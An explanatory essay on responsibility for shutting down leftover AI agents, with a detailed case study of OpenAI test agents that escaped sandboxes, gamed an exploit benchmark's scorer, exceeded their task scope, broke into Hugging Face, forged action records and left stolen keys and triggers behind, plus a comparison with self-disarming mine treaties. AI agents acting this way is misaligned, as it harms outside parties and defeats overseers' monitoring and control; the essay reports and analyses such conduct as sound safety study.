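# Who must find and shut down autonomous AI agents left running after their mission ends

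## What a leftover agent is and who could stop it

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions through tools such as a browser, a command line or a payment account. Companies use agents to retrieve data, write code, run routine office tasks and watch for security problems. A leftover agent is one that can still act after its task ends or the person responsible for it stops supervising it. It may be active or idle, and it need not have malfunctioned.

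Suppose an employee builds an agent that reads a company's incoming invoices every night and copies the amounts into the accounting system. The employee then takes a job elsewhere, and the company closes their email and login on their last day. But the agent signs in with its own keys, which are not on anyone's checklist, so it runs again that night. Obsidian Security, which sells software to address this problem, likewise says that the departure procedure covers the human account but misses the agent's, and that afterward no one receives the agent's alerts or reviews its activity. Microsoft, whose Copilot Studio lets office staff build agents, says that an agent "becomes orphaned" when its owner leaves or changes roles. Since March 2026, Microsoft has let administrators assign such an agent to a new owner.

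### What keeps an agent going

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), describes an agent as a loop. The model plans a step, a controlling program called a harness turns the plan into an action, and the result goes back to the model, which plans again. The loop depends on a developer, a deployer and a host. The developer is the organisation that trains the model and, for hosted models, runs it. The deployer is the person or organisation that sets the agent to work and gives it its task and permissions. The host owns the computers, network or platform on which the agent runs. One company can fill all three roles, but they are often split.

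| Part | What it does | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Chooses each action | The developer, if the model runs on its servers; otherwise whoever controls the computer that runs it |
| Controlling program | Turns the model's output into actions and returns the results | The deployer, or a platform company that runs the program for the deployer |
| Credentials | Open accounts, databases and other services | The service that issued them, or the deployer's administrators |
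| Computers | Run the program, and sometimes the model | The host |
| Money | Pays for model use, computing and purchases | The account holder, or the bank or card company |
| Stored instructions | Set what the agent does when it next starts | Whoever controls the disk or account that holds them |

Cutting off one part may only pause the agent. OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework for personal agents, keeps its instructions in ordinary files. According to *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026), one file holds long-term knowledge, another defines background tasks, and the framework loads them at the start of each session. Killing the program but leaving the files stops the agent only until the next restart. Hu and Fangting (2026) point out in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* that an agent on a blockchain similarly freezes when its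 wallet is empty and revives as soon as anyone adds funds, even decades later.

Disabling an agent's identity is one of the most common ways that companies limit its access, but this is less simple than it looks because the agent may not be the only user of that identity. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports on a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. It found that 43% of organisations ran agents through a shared or generic account and 31% let them operate under a human user's identity. Many used more than one method. An administrator who disables a shared account also stops everything else that uses it. An agent that uses its creator's own login may well stop when the company closes that login, so this sloppier arrangement is safer in that one respect.

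Platform controls also have gaps. Microsoft gives administrators a button that blocks an agent for the whole organisation. The block applies in Copilot and other products such as Outlook and Teams if an employee made the agent in Copilot Studio, but it affects only the agent's availability in Copilot Chat if the employee made it in SharePoint or Microsoft Foundry.

### Hosted models and downloaded weights

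With a hosted model, the controlling program sends a request to the developer's servers at every turn of the loop. The request contains the task, what has happened so far, and a key that identifies the paying account. If the developer refuses the key, the agent gets no answer and has no next action. The developer can do this without knowing where the agent runs or who built it.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an experiment with agents that had email, chat accounts and file access on a live server. Researchers tested how the policies of a model's provider affect what an agent does. One agent, Quinn, ran on Kimi K2.5, a model hosted by its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI. When researchers asked Quinn about the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, or about research on censorship in language models, Moonshot's service cut off the reply with the message "An unknown error occurred".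 Quinn could not finish the task, and its users got no explanation. The interruptions seem to have been politically motivated and covered only certain topics, but a developer that wanted to stop an agent altogether would use the same connection.

An agent running on downloaded weights makes no such request. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with the file and a powerful enough computer can run it. The developer may not know that a particular copy exists. It can stop offering the file, but people will still have the copies they already downloaded. *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites the definition of "full shutdown" in a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. That definition covered the model and those derivatives "controlled by the developer", so it would not cover a copy on a stranger's machine.

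Even when a developer hosts the model, its power to stop an agent is limited. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) notes that most chat agents depend on another company's model, so a seller or deployer that loses one developer's service can try another's. Some of what an agent sets up, such as a scheduled script, also never calls a model.

### How agents come to be left running

The most common case is probably the forgotten agent, like the one that reads invoices. Its creator has moved on, or a newer agent has replaced it. The organisation that deployed it still has full control over it but doesn't know it is there. *AGENTOPS03-BP01 Define an agent lifecycle with clear SME ownership, testing, and governance*, customer guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lists leaving retired agents running "with active permissions" long after their replacement as a common mistake.

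Agents can also start other agents and give them parts of a task. If someone stops the parent and the sub-agents keep running, the sub-agents are orphaned. (Microsoft uses the word for an agent whose owner has left, but engineers more often use it for a process that has lost its parent.) Reid and colleagues see this as a gap in how an organisation tracks its agents' identities and lifecycles. A stop signal should pass from parent to sub-agent, but it does so only if someone has built that in. Some ordinary coding tools have a smaller version of the problem. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents with operating systems, reports that Claude and Gemini tools leave background processes behind, while OpenAI's Codex clears them away.

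Other agents are ownerless because the person or organisation behind them is gone. Hu and Fangting name three ways this can happen: the owner dies, loses the keys needed to reach the agent, or is an online organisation that dissolves. Their paper is speculative design, built around an imaginary technical standard dated 2035, and concerns blockchain agents that could keep paying their own running costs. But agents could lose their owners in ordinary ways too. A small firm that closes with a prepaid server still switched on could leave an agent in much the same position until the money ran out.

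The remaining possibility is an agent that has moved or copied itself to somewhere its operator cannot reach. Reid and colleagues call the copying form rogue replication, in which an agent secures computing power, duplicates itself and evades shutdown, so that instances an organisation believes it has retired persist as a "shadow population". They explain how this could happen but do not report a case of it, and they place it at the edge of what a deployer can address. Agents have already exceeded the limits set for them, however. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) includes this among several such cases.

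The obstacle to stopping a leftover agent depends on the case. The owner of a forgotten agent can stop it but doesn't know it is still running, and much the same is true of orphaned sub-agents. The operator of an escaped agent may know about it but be unable to stop it. The host of an ownerless agent may know about it and be able to stop it, but have no clear duty to do so.

### What companies know about their own agents

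Forgotten agents are the only kind with much data, and most direct counts of them come from companies that sell tools for finding agents. The broadest survey without such a sponsor comes from ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, which polled more than 3,400 people. Asked how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, 56% did not know, and another 32% thought they could do it within an hour. Only 12% said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. ISACA asked about AI systems in general, so the results are only indirect evidence about leftover agents, and ISACA itself sells AI courses and credentials. Still, a company that does not know how quickly it could stop an AI system in use is unlikely to do better with a forgotten agent.

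Arrakis Security counted idle agents directly, examining thousands of agents at its own customers over 12 weeks. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 44% of the enabled agents had not run for 180 days. Arrakis gives more prominence to a 60-day figure, but that would count agents that run once a quarter as dormant. Even 180 days without a run does not show that an agent has been forgotten, since one that prepares annual accounts is idle for most of the year. A count of idle agents also misses those that still run unwatched, such as the invoice agent, which runs every night. Idle agents can still do harm, because anyone who knows the right web address can start some of them from outside, with their stored credentials intact.

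A second survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, of 418 IT and security professionals, found that 21% had a formal process for decommissioning agents. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) discloses that Token Security, which sells agent-security software, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Most respondents said they had discovered unknown agents at some point in the past year, which is slightly weaker than the press release's claim that most enterprises "have unknown AI agents in their environments". These figures suggest that forgotten agents are common, but they are too limited to show how many there are or how much harm they do.

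### Finding, stopping, cleaning up and paying

Shutting down an agent involves finding it, stopping it, removing what it leaves behind, and paying for the work. The same person need not do all four.

Finding an agent includes finding out what it is doing. In *Agents of Chaos*, an owner saw two agents in what looked like an endless exchange, panicked and took one of them down. A user had in fact been prompting them every few messages, and the researchers came to regard the shutdown as an overreaction. They then set up a real loop by having a person who did not own the agents tell each to answer whatever the other posted. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the units of text by which developers usually charge.

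In another of their tests, a user asked an agent named Ash to keep a time stamp in a file up to date and to monitor whether it went stale. Ash wrote two scripts with no stopping condition and reported "Setup Complete!" When the user asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash said that, among other problems, the processes would be hard to kill later, but it left the first two running. Stopping Ash would not by itself have stopped either script. The scripts are residue, a term for the accounts, credentials, scheduled jobs, stored instructions, copies and sub-agents that an agent leaves behind and that can still have effects. Removing residue is called cleanup.

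Engineers already separate stopping an agent from cleaning up after it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes revocation, which ends an agent's active session, from de-provisioning, which permanently removes its identity and permissions and transfers or retires whatever it owned. A company that skips de-provisioning leaves a "persistent backdoor". AWS recommends an emergency switch that immediately halts an agent and revokes its permissions, and a separate decommissioning procedure that first checks which other systems depend on it. The switch has to be fast, but decommissioning requires care because someone who hurriedly shut down the invoice agent might not learn until the end of the month that the accounts relied on it.

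Technical guidance covers payment less than any other duty. Someone has to pay for running the agent, for the labour of finding and removing it, and for any damage to outsiders. In the nine-day exchange, a stranger started the loop, and it used the owner's resources. Within one company, the budget covers all of these costs. Once the deployer has gone, or the agent has harmed someone else, it is unclear who should pay.

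### Developer, deployer, host and state

The deployer is the obvious candidate for all four duties because it chose the task and granted the permissions. But a deployer is usually an organisation, so someone inside it has to carry them out. In a survey reported by Help Net Security, 28% of organisations held security or IT responsible when an agent did something unintended, 25% development or engineering, and 18% the business or product owner; 15% were unsure. Administrators can now reassign ownerless agents to managers in bulk, according to Microsoft's notice *MC1308854*. This gives each agent a named owner, but a manager who receives many at once may know little about what they do.

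A developer that hosts the model can stop an agent wherever the rest of it runs. But it is harder for the developer to tell whether it should, because forgotten agents and useful ones send similar requests. The developer also usually can't access the deployer's accounts to clean up afterwards. When the developer runs the whole product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT Agent, which works inside a hosted virtual computer, the same company can be responsible for both stopping the agent and clearing its workspace.

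The host can switch off the machine or close the account, and may be the only party left when an owner disappears. But it may not know that a process on its servers is an agent, or who owns it. Reid and colleagues note that no common issuer assigns identities to agents that people run for themselves, and that a commercial platform has no incentive to identify agents it does not control. When an agent runs on an office computer or a home laptop, the host and deployer are often the same person, so there is no separate host to stop the agent if the deployer doesn't.

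A state seldom sees the agent or holds its keys. It can order the other three to act, act itself when none of them will, and spend public money on the work. Much of what governments have produced so far is advice. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from national cyber agencies, treats accountability as one of five groups of risk, along with privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, and structure. Reid and colleagues find that no central party has the standing to enforce a shutdown of agents on the open internet across different deployers' systems.

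## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had trained the models, assigned the agents their tasks and run the agents on its own systems, so it was their developer, deployer and host. Even so, it did not learn that the intruders were its agents until 20 July, a week after the worst of the break-in.

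Most of what is public about the incident comes from the technical report that OpenAI published in August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) provide the only outside check on it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, for which they examined about 1,300 agent transcripts over six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information, but they state that it redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. The agreed scope of the investigation ended on 13 July and excluded OpenAI's response, so the company's own account of its internal shutdown and cleanup is the only detailed one.

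### Missed chances to stop the test

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and ran the test in isolated virtual computers called sandboxes. These had no direct internet access, but agents could fetch software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted internally. Thousands of agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart therefore shared one service.

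Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, since 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models. Agents stuck on tasks like these looked for ways to cheat. Agents had begun leaving one another notes in Artifactory in May, while OpenAI was still training the models. The notes grew into a message board where agents shared what they had found, including ways to reach the internet.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed some of this in late May, including unauthorized internet access and an agent using the message board. This information did not reach the leaders who handled the security incident in early July.

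On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced this to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into other systems. The on-call staff still advised that nobody needed to stop the run. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. The staff may have excused the activity more readily because a hacking test is supposed to look like hacking. Agents had had administrator access to Artifactory since the previous day, and they kept using it for another week.

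The next chance came only because the agents' heavy use of Artifactory knocked it out late on 4 July. Responders investigating the next day found an administrator account, repositories and add-on programs that no employee had authorised. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials, and by early on 6 July they had a rebuilt version running. They also told JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory, about the flaw that had given the agents administrator access. As a side effect, the rebuild wiped the message board.

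OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached a public website. Later that day they created a new message board by a different method. The research model behind most of these agents had been in training while the old board existed, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels between agents. Wiping the old board deleted its messages but did not change the model's tendency to create such boards.

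Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the new board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model, which OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public product. Between 10 and 13 July, the agents used leaked credentials and previously unknown flaws to get into Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

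OpenAI did not stop the attack, because it did not yet know about it. It had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not applied them to these evaluations. Many of the runs simply ended. By the morning of 12 July, every central coordinator of the attack that Wijk and colleagues could identify had finished its run, and activity fell sharply. Meanwhile, Hugging Face was removing the intruders from its systems. A limit on how long each agent can run is a useful backstop, but it gave only partial protection here, because OpenAI kept starting new runs and new agents could use what earlier ones had left behind.

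### How the two companies found they had the same intruder

Hugging Face detected the break-in with its own monitoring, which uses language models to sort security signals. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack from start to finish. The company had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions, but it did not know whose agents they were or which model they used. It could not tell whether they used a hosted model whose restrictions someone had bypassed or an open-weight model with no restrictions.

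Hugging Face could evict the agents from its machines, but it could not stop them at their source and did not know whom to ask. When it began investigating, it gave the attack logs to commercial hosted models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone mounting one. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. A smaller host without such a model ready would have taken longer to investigate.

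On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's own alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory. Nothing in it pointed to Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime agents had read 956 stored secrets, taken control of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account. (Three minutes before the shutdown began, one agent also solved its assigned exercise.)

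The link came from an account on a storage service belonging to a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1. Agents had used a leaked password to get into the account and kept stolen material there. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved from the account, and contacted Hugging Face. It had already replaced two of those credentials during its own cleanup. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

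The network name might have led Hugging Face to OpenAI sooner, although it is unclear when investigators noticed it or whether it was recognisable. The two companies traced the agents to OpenAI when they compared evidence, which they did because OpenAI happened to investigate a separate alert and then called Hugging Face. Identifiers attached to agents might have revealed the source faster, but an identifier that an agent could edit would not have been much use. These agents were working on ways to falsify records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contain faked entries.

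### What OpenAI had to shut down and remove

The cleanup inside OpenAI took ten days, even though the company had complete control of the systems.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 20 July | Terminated six pods (units of running software) that agents had created, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made |
| 20 July | Blocked ExploitGym from running anywhere and cut the research sandboxes off from Artifactory |
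| By 23 July | Reported that all workloads using the research model's family had shut down, and locked the weights |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | Shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family |

The last entry is the most relevant to leftover agents. Six days after the reported shutdown of the whole family, OpenAI found a checkpoint still running with little traffic. Like the company with the forgotten invoice agent, OpenAI evidently had no complete list of what was running. Many organisations keep worse records than a leading AI developer does during its most serious security incident, so they should probably expect to miss things too.

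OpenAI also started rebuilding the compromised cluster, its database and its storage, and moved the research model's checkpoints into restricted storage. It disabled the message repositories rather than deleting them, which left evidence to examine. Wijk and colleagues later worked from a copy that OpenAI had made on 20 July.

OpenAI had less power outside its own network. In an update to its July announcement, it said its agents had used four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI could remove files from the storage account, but it had to notify the services and rely on them for much of the rest. Hugging Face had to rebuild its own machines. Earlier, in late May, agents in an unrelated training run had used leaked credentials to set up relay programs on Hugging Face's public platform. OpenAI describes these relays in its technical report but does not say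 whether anyone has taken them down.

Each company seems to have paid for its own cleanup. Hugging Face hired outside forensic specialists, and its staff worked around the clock. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that the chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to help build cyber defences. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its restricted cybersecurity programme and helped with its review, but OpenAI's technical report does not mention compensation. Establishing what had happened was also expensive. Wijk and colleagues took no fee, but they used roughly $400,000 of free model access from OpenAI to read the transcripts, because there were too many for people to read in the time available.

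### Keys that later agents found

On 13 July, agents stole a signing key from Artifactory. Anyone with the key could issue credentials that the system would accept as genuine. The agents left the key, and code for using it, in a part of Artifactory that other agents could read without logging in.

Six days later, agents in a separate test run found this material. They ran on a different unreleased model, from the same family as OpenAI's forthcoming Astra but with different later training. With the key, they issued themselves new administrator credentials and regained the earlier agents' access. From there, agents took over a cluster and reached OpenAI's stored secrets.

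This is the clearest evidence in the case that stopping an agent is not enough. Shutting down every agent from the original attack on 14 July would have left the stolen key usable. Deleting the administrator accounts would not have been enough either, because anyone with the key could create another. OpenAI observes that agents that could generate new credentials did not need to keep a hidden program running in the system. OpenAI had to invalidate the key, and it first had to know that the key had been stolen.

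The agents left the key behind while doing other work, but they left other things behind deliberately. Wijk and colleagues found that agents set up triggers that went off when they submitted their answers. The triggers sent information about the scoring system back to the message board after the agent had stopped running. A responder who looked only for active agents would have missed these triggers.

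OpenAI has since reported a related problem with stored instructions. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes an unreleased Astra-family model that wrote instructions into summaries of its own earlier work, including some to ignore messages from the developer. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. As with OpenClaw's instruction files, restarting the model doesn't fix the problem unless someone checks what it will read.

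OpenAI left the key where other agents could find it and suffered when they did, so it had a strong reason to clean up properly. On a platform that many customers share, one customer's agents could leave credentials that another customer's agents pick up, and the first customer might never hear of it.

### Whether the agents were "rogue"

The agents were still working on the test OpenAI had given them when they broke into Hugging Face. That is an objection to calling them rogue, as news coverage often does with agents like these and as TechTarget did when it included the incident among its cases. In its first announcement, OpenAI called them "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". They broke in to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could get a passing mark on tasks they could not solve honestly.

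The transcripts mostly support this. Within hours of creating the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks. They continued because a research paper about ExploitGym led them to believe that the scorer would also check how they had got the answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the agents attacked another company for days without improving their scores.

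The agents went beyond "pursuing an assigned task". Their instructions told them to use one specified vulnerability and warned that they would fail if they used anything else. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* points out that nobody told them to target Hugging Face. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope, but more than 90% of the 533 active on the board at that stage soon joined it. A few refused. Others drifted away from their own tasks and ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own scores but would give the group information. One wrote, "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." Another hesitated over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when a fellow agent posted "GO".

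It is fair to call these agents "rogue" because they were disobedient, but the word is misleading if it suggests that no one could control them. OpenAI held the weights and ran the computers, and could have ended the test on any day from 27 June onward. OpenAI's report also describes nothing like the rogue replication that Reid and colleagues warn about. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a column published soon after the incident, complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge its implications. That complaint has some force, and objecting to the word "rogue" should not be a way to play down the incident. OpenAI had full control and failed to use it for more than three weeks, which is hardly more reassuring than if it had lost control of the agents.

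For the same reason, the case is an imperfect guide to leftover agents. Most of these agents had live tasks, and their operator, whose supervision had lapsed but not ended, was solvent, well staffed and willing to admit what had happened. Only the residue and the stray checkpoint closely resemble what a departed employee or a defunct company might leave behind. If the agents had been running on downloaded weights for a firm that no longer existed, Hugging Face could still have detected and evicted them. But no developer would have had an alert to investigate or a way to cut off the model, and no one else would have had records matching the stolen credentials.

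### What OpenAI changed

The change that bears most directly on 27 June is that staff now need a reason to let an activity continue after a serious security alert. In June, the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that examines models' internal activity, available reasoning and tool use. If it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false positive. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

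Whether the rule would have worked on 27 June depends on what counts as a false positive. The responders that day explained the alert by the hacking test that was running, and someone might still accept that explanation under the new rule. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made that estimate afterwards, with monitors it had improved using knowledge of the incident. The June alert also reached people. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when the staff it pages do not respond.

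OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. Few ordinary deployers of agents are likely to devote that much computing to monitoring, and they would also need staff to respond to its alerts.

Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of these incidents. But researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better controls alone will not prevent similar ones as agents become more capable. OpenAI closed a known hole in the early July rebuild, and agents found another way out within two days, which supports the researchers' view. The June decision supports the security experts, because stopping that run required no new technology.

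OpenAI has also become more willing to stop its own work. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. This second escape happened despite the August measures, but OpenAI stopped testing, whereas in June it had continued.

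On 9 November OpenAI introduced Control Room, which its *Safety* news page describes as a way "to track and stop AI workloads". Nine days later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a central system that can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

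A 35-second halt is much faster than the July response, when responders began stopping runs on the 19th and did not fully block new ones until the 20th. But the 35 seconds are counted from the order to stop, and most of the delay came before that order. Twenty-two days passed between the June alert and the first attempt to stop the tests permanently. The automatic stop may therefore matter more than the fast one, because it doesn't depend on someone deciding to act, but neither would have dealt with the signing key.

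OpenAI also gave itself six business days to disclose misbehaviour by its models when a case is ready to publish, and 12 when it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases involving third parties, presumably including another break-in like the one at Hugging Face, take longer. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because no industry-wide framework set explicit disclosure standards. A bill followed the incident, but the 30-minute rule and the disclosure deadlines are company policies that OpenAI can change.

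In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to require developers, companies that run models for others, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. That duty would have covered OpenAI's sandboxes and package store. It is less clear who would have had to remove what OpenAI's agents left on Hugging Face or in a stranger's storage account, because OpenAI did not control those systems and their owners had not sent the agents.

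## Mines that must disarm themselves

Navies faced a version of this problem more than a century ago. A drifting mine soon reaches water its owner doesn't control, where it threatens people who have no part in the war. Nobody could expect to find them all, so governments agreed that the mines should disarm themselves.

Article 1 of Hague Convention VIII, adopted in 1907, forbids laying an unanchored contact mine (one that explodes when a ship touches it) unless the mine becomes harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it. An anchored contact mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring, and a torpedo must become harmless if it misses its target.

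The Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 had shown why mines needed to disarm themselves. China, which was neutral, told the conference that mines from that war had sunk fishing boats and junks and killed 500 to 600 of its people. Britain wanted to ban unanchored mines altogether, but the one-hour limit still allowed a fleeing ship to drop them in the path of its pursuer.

Anchored mines can meet the rule with a simple mechanism. In one common design, the pull of the mooring cable holds a switch closed. If the cable breaks, a spring opens the switch, so a collision no longer sets off the mine. This works even if the navy that laid the mine has lost the war or never learns that the cable broke.

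The one-hour limit starts when the person who laid the mine loses control of it, which is roughly when an AI agent becomes a leftover one. But the convention sets no test for the mechanism, and it lets states without suitable mines convert their stocks "as soon as possible". Some mines have stayed live while adrift. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, loose mines reached the Turkish and Romanian coasts, and one damaged a Romanian minesweeper that September. Russia and Ukraine blamed each other for the mines.

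### The 30-day and 120-day limits

Land mines have had a comparable rule, with numerical requirements, since 1996. It is in Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Amended Protocol II covers mines and booby traps, and its strictest expiry rule applies to remotely delivered anti-personnel mines, which artillery, rockets or aircraft scatter. An army can record roughly where it scattered them, but not where each one landed.

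Every such mine needs two mechanisms. The first destroys the mine, and no more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. The second is a back-up called self-deactivation, in which the mine stops working because an essential part, such as a battery, runs out. With both mechanisms, no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. The protocol also recognises self-neutralisation, in which a built-in mechanism disables the mine without blowing it up.

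Suppose an army scatters 10,000 mines and all of them activate. The limits allow up to 1,000 that have not self-destructed by day 30, and up to 10 that still work at day 120. If the self-destruct mechanism leaves 1,000 mines at day 30, the back-up has to disable at least 990 of them, so it can fail on only 1%. If the mechanism leaves only 100, the back-up can fail on 10% and still meet the day-120 limit.

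The 990 disabled mines still contain explosive. Someone clearing the field cannot tell by looking which ten are live, so they must treat all 1,000 as dangerous. The rule therefore does more to prevent casualties than to reduce clearance work.

The limits are also less strict than they look. The percentages cover only activated mines, so a mine that never arms on landing doesn't count. The protocol requires states to design and build mines to this standard, but no international body tests them. States that were unable to comply at once could postpone the requirements for older mines for up to nine years, and China and Pakistan did so. Hand-placed anti-personnel mines need the two mechanisms only outside fenced, marked and monitored areas. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires similar mechanisms only "to the extent feasible" and sets no percentages.

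When the army buys the mine, it also pays for the disarming that someone else might otherwise have to do later. The mine expires on schedule even if the army has dissolved or its government has fallen. The same feature would be useful in an agent whose owner might disappear. Letting the agent run until its money runs out is not a reliable substitute, because anyone can add more. The protocol requires the battery, or another part the mine needs to work, to run out irreversibly.

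### How well the mechanisms have worked

The United States scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines during the 1991 Gulf War. The US Defense Department has claimed that such mines are 99.99% reliable, which would have left about 12 unexploded. In 2002 the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported that a contractor had found nearly 2,000 unexploded ones in one of Kuwait's seven clearance sectors.

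Those finds amount to about 1.7% of all the mines that US forces scattered. The true share must be higher unless the other six sectors and Iraq had none. Even 1.7% is far worse than the Defense Department's figure, but the true share could still be within the 10% that the protocol later allowed. The finds also don't show that the mines were live, because some may never have armed themselves and others may have had flat batteries.

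The American mines need electricity to explode, so a fault in the electronics that prevents self-destruction may well prevent the mine from working at all. The PFM-1S, a small plastic mine of Soviet design, lacks this safeguard. It should destroy itself within about 40 hours, but its fuse responds to pressure and doesn't use a battery, so the mine can remain dangerous for years if self-destruction fails.

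American officials cite tens of thousands of tests in support of their reliability figures, but results from a test range can be misleading. The M85 is a bomblet that artillery shells release in large numbers, with a back-up mechanism that should set it off if it does not explode on impact. Tests suggested that about 1% would fail. Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian group that clears explosives, studied strike sites in southern Lebanon after the 2006 war and put the figure at about 10%. Bomblets in war land on soft soil, in trees and on slopes, and may have spent years in storage. The M85 is not a mine, and its back-up acts within seconds rather than days, so the 10% figure does not apply directly to mines. But the gap between the two figures is a good reason to distrust a failure rate that only the manufacturer or the army has measured.

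The evidence on battery-powered mines fits the 120-day limit better than it fits claims of near-perfect self-destruction. Mines with a self-destruct mechanism but no back-up warrant much less confidence.

### Self-destructing mines and the total ban

Many governments thought Amended Protocol II did not go far enough. In 1997 they concluded the Ottawa Convention, which bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines and makes no exception for those that self-destruct. At the final negotiations in Oslo, the United States tried to keep the self-destructing anti-personnel mines that it packs together with anti-tank mines. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and South Korea also stayed out, although all of them have joined Amended Protocol II.

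Supporters of self-destructing mines argue that the humanitarian problem comes mainly from mines that stay live for decades. A time limit removes most of that danger and still lets an army use mines to protect an exposed flank or to stop enemy soldiers from clearing anti-tank mines by hand. It also helps the army's own troops, who may need to cross the same ground days later. The United States relied on this reasoning in November 2024, when it agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine and stressed that their batteries would run down within weeks.

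Supporters of the ban reply that a child can set off a live mine as easily as a soldier can, however short the mine's life. Scattering systems also make it easy to lay mines in very large numbers. If an army used 118,000 anti-personnel mines that exactly met the protocol's limit, 118 could still work after 120 days, and people living nearby would not know where they were. An exception would also have favoured rich armies and given poorer ones a reason to keep the cheap mines they already had. Finally, a total ban is easier to check, because an inspector who finds a stockpile of anti-personnel mines does not have to work out how reliable their batteries are.

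The strongest argument for self-destructing mines is that they leave fewer live mines behind after a war, if the reliability figures are right. They still endanger civilians while they are live, and a better timer would not change that. The Ottawa Convention still binds most of the world's governments, although several European states withdrew from it in 2025 and 2026.

Time limits on AI agents have the same weakness. They would stop a forgotten agent from running for years, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and stole its code within four days, while they still had a task to finish.

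### The draft rule for autonomous weapons

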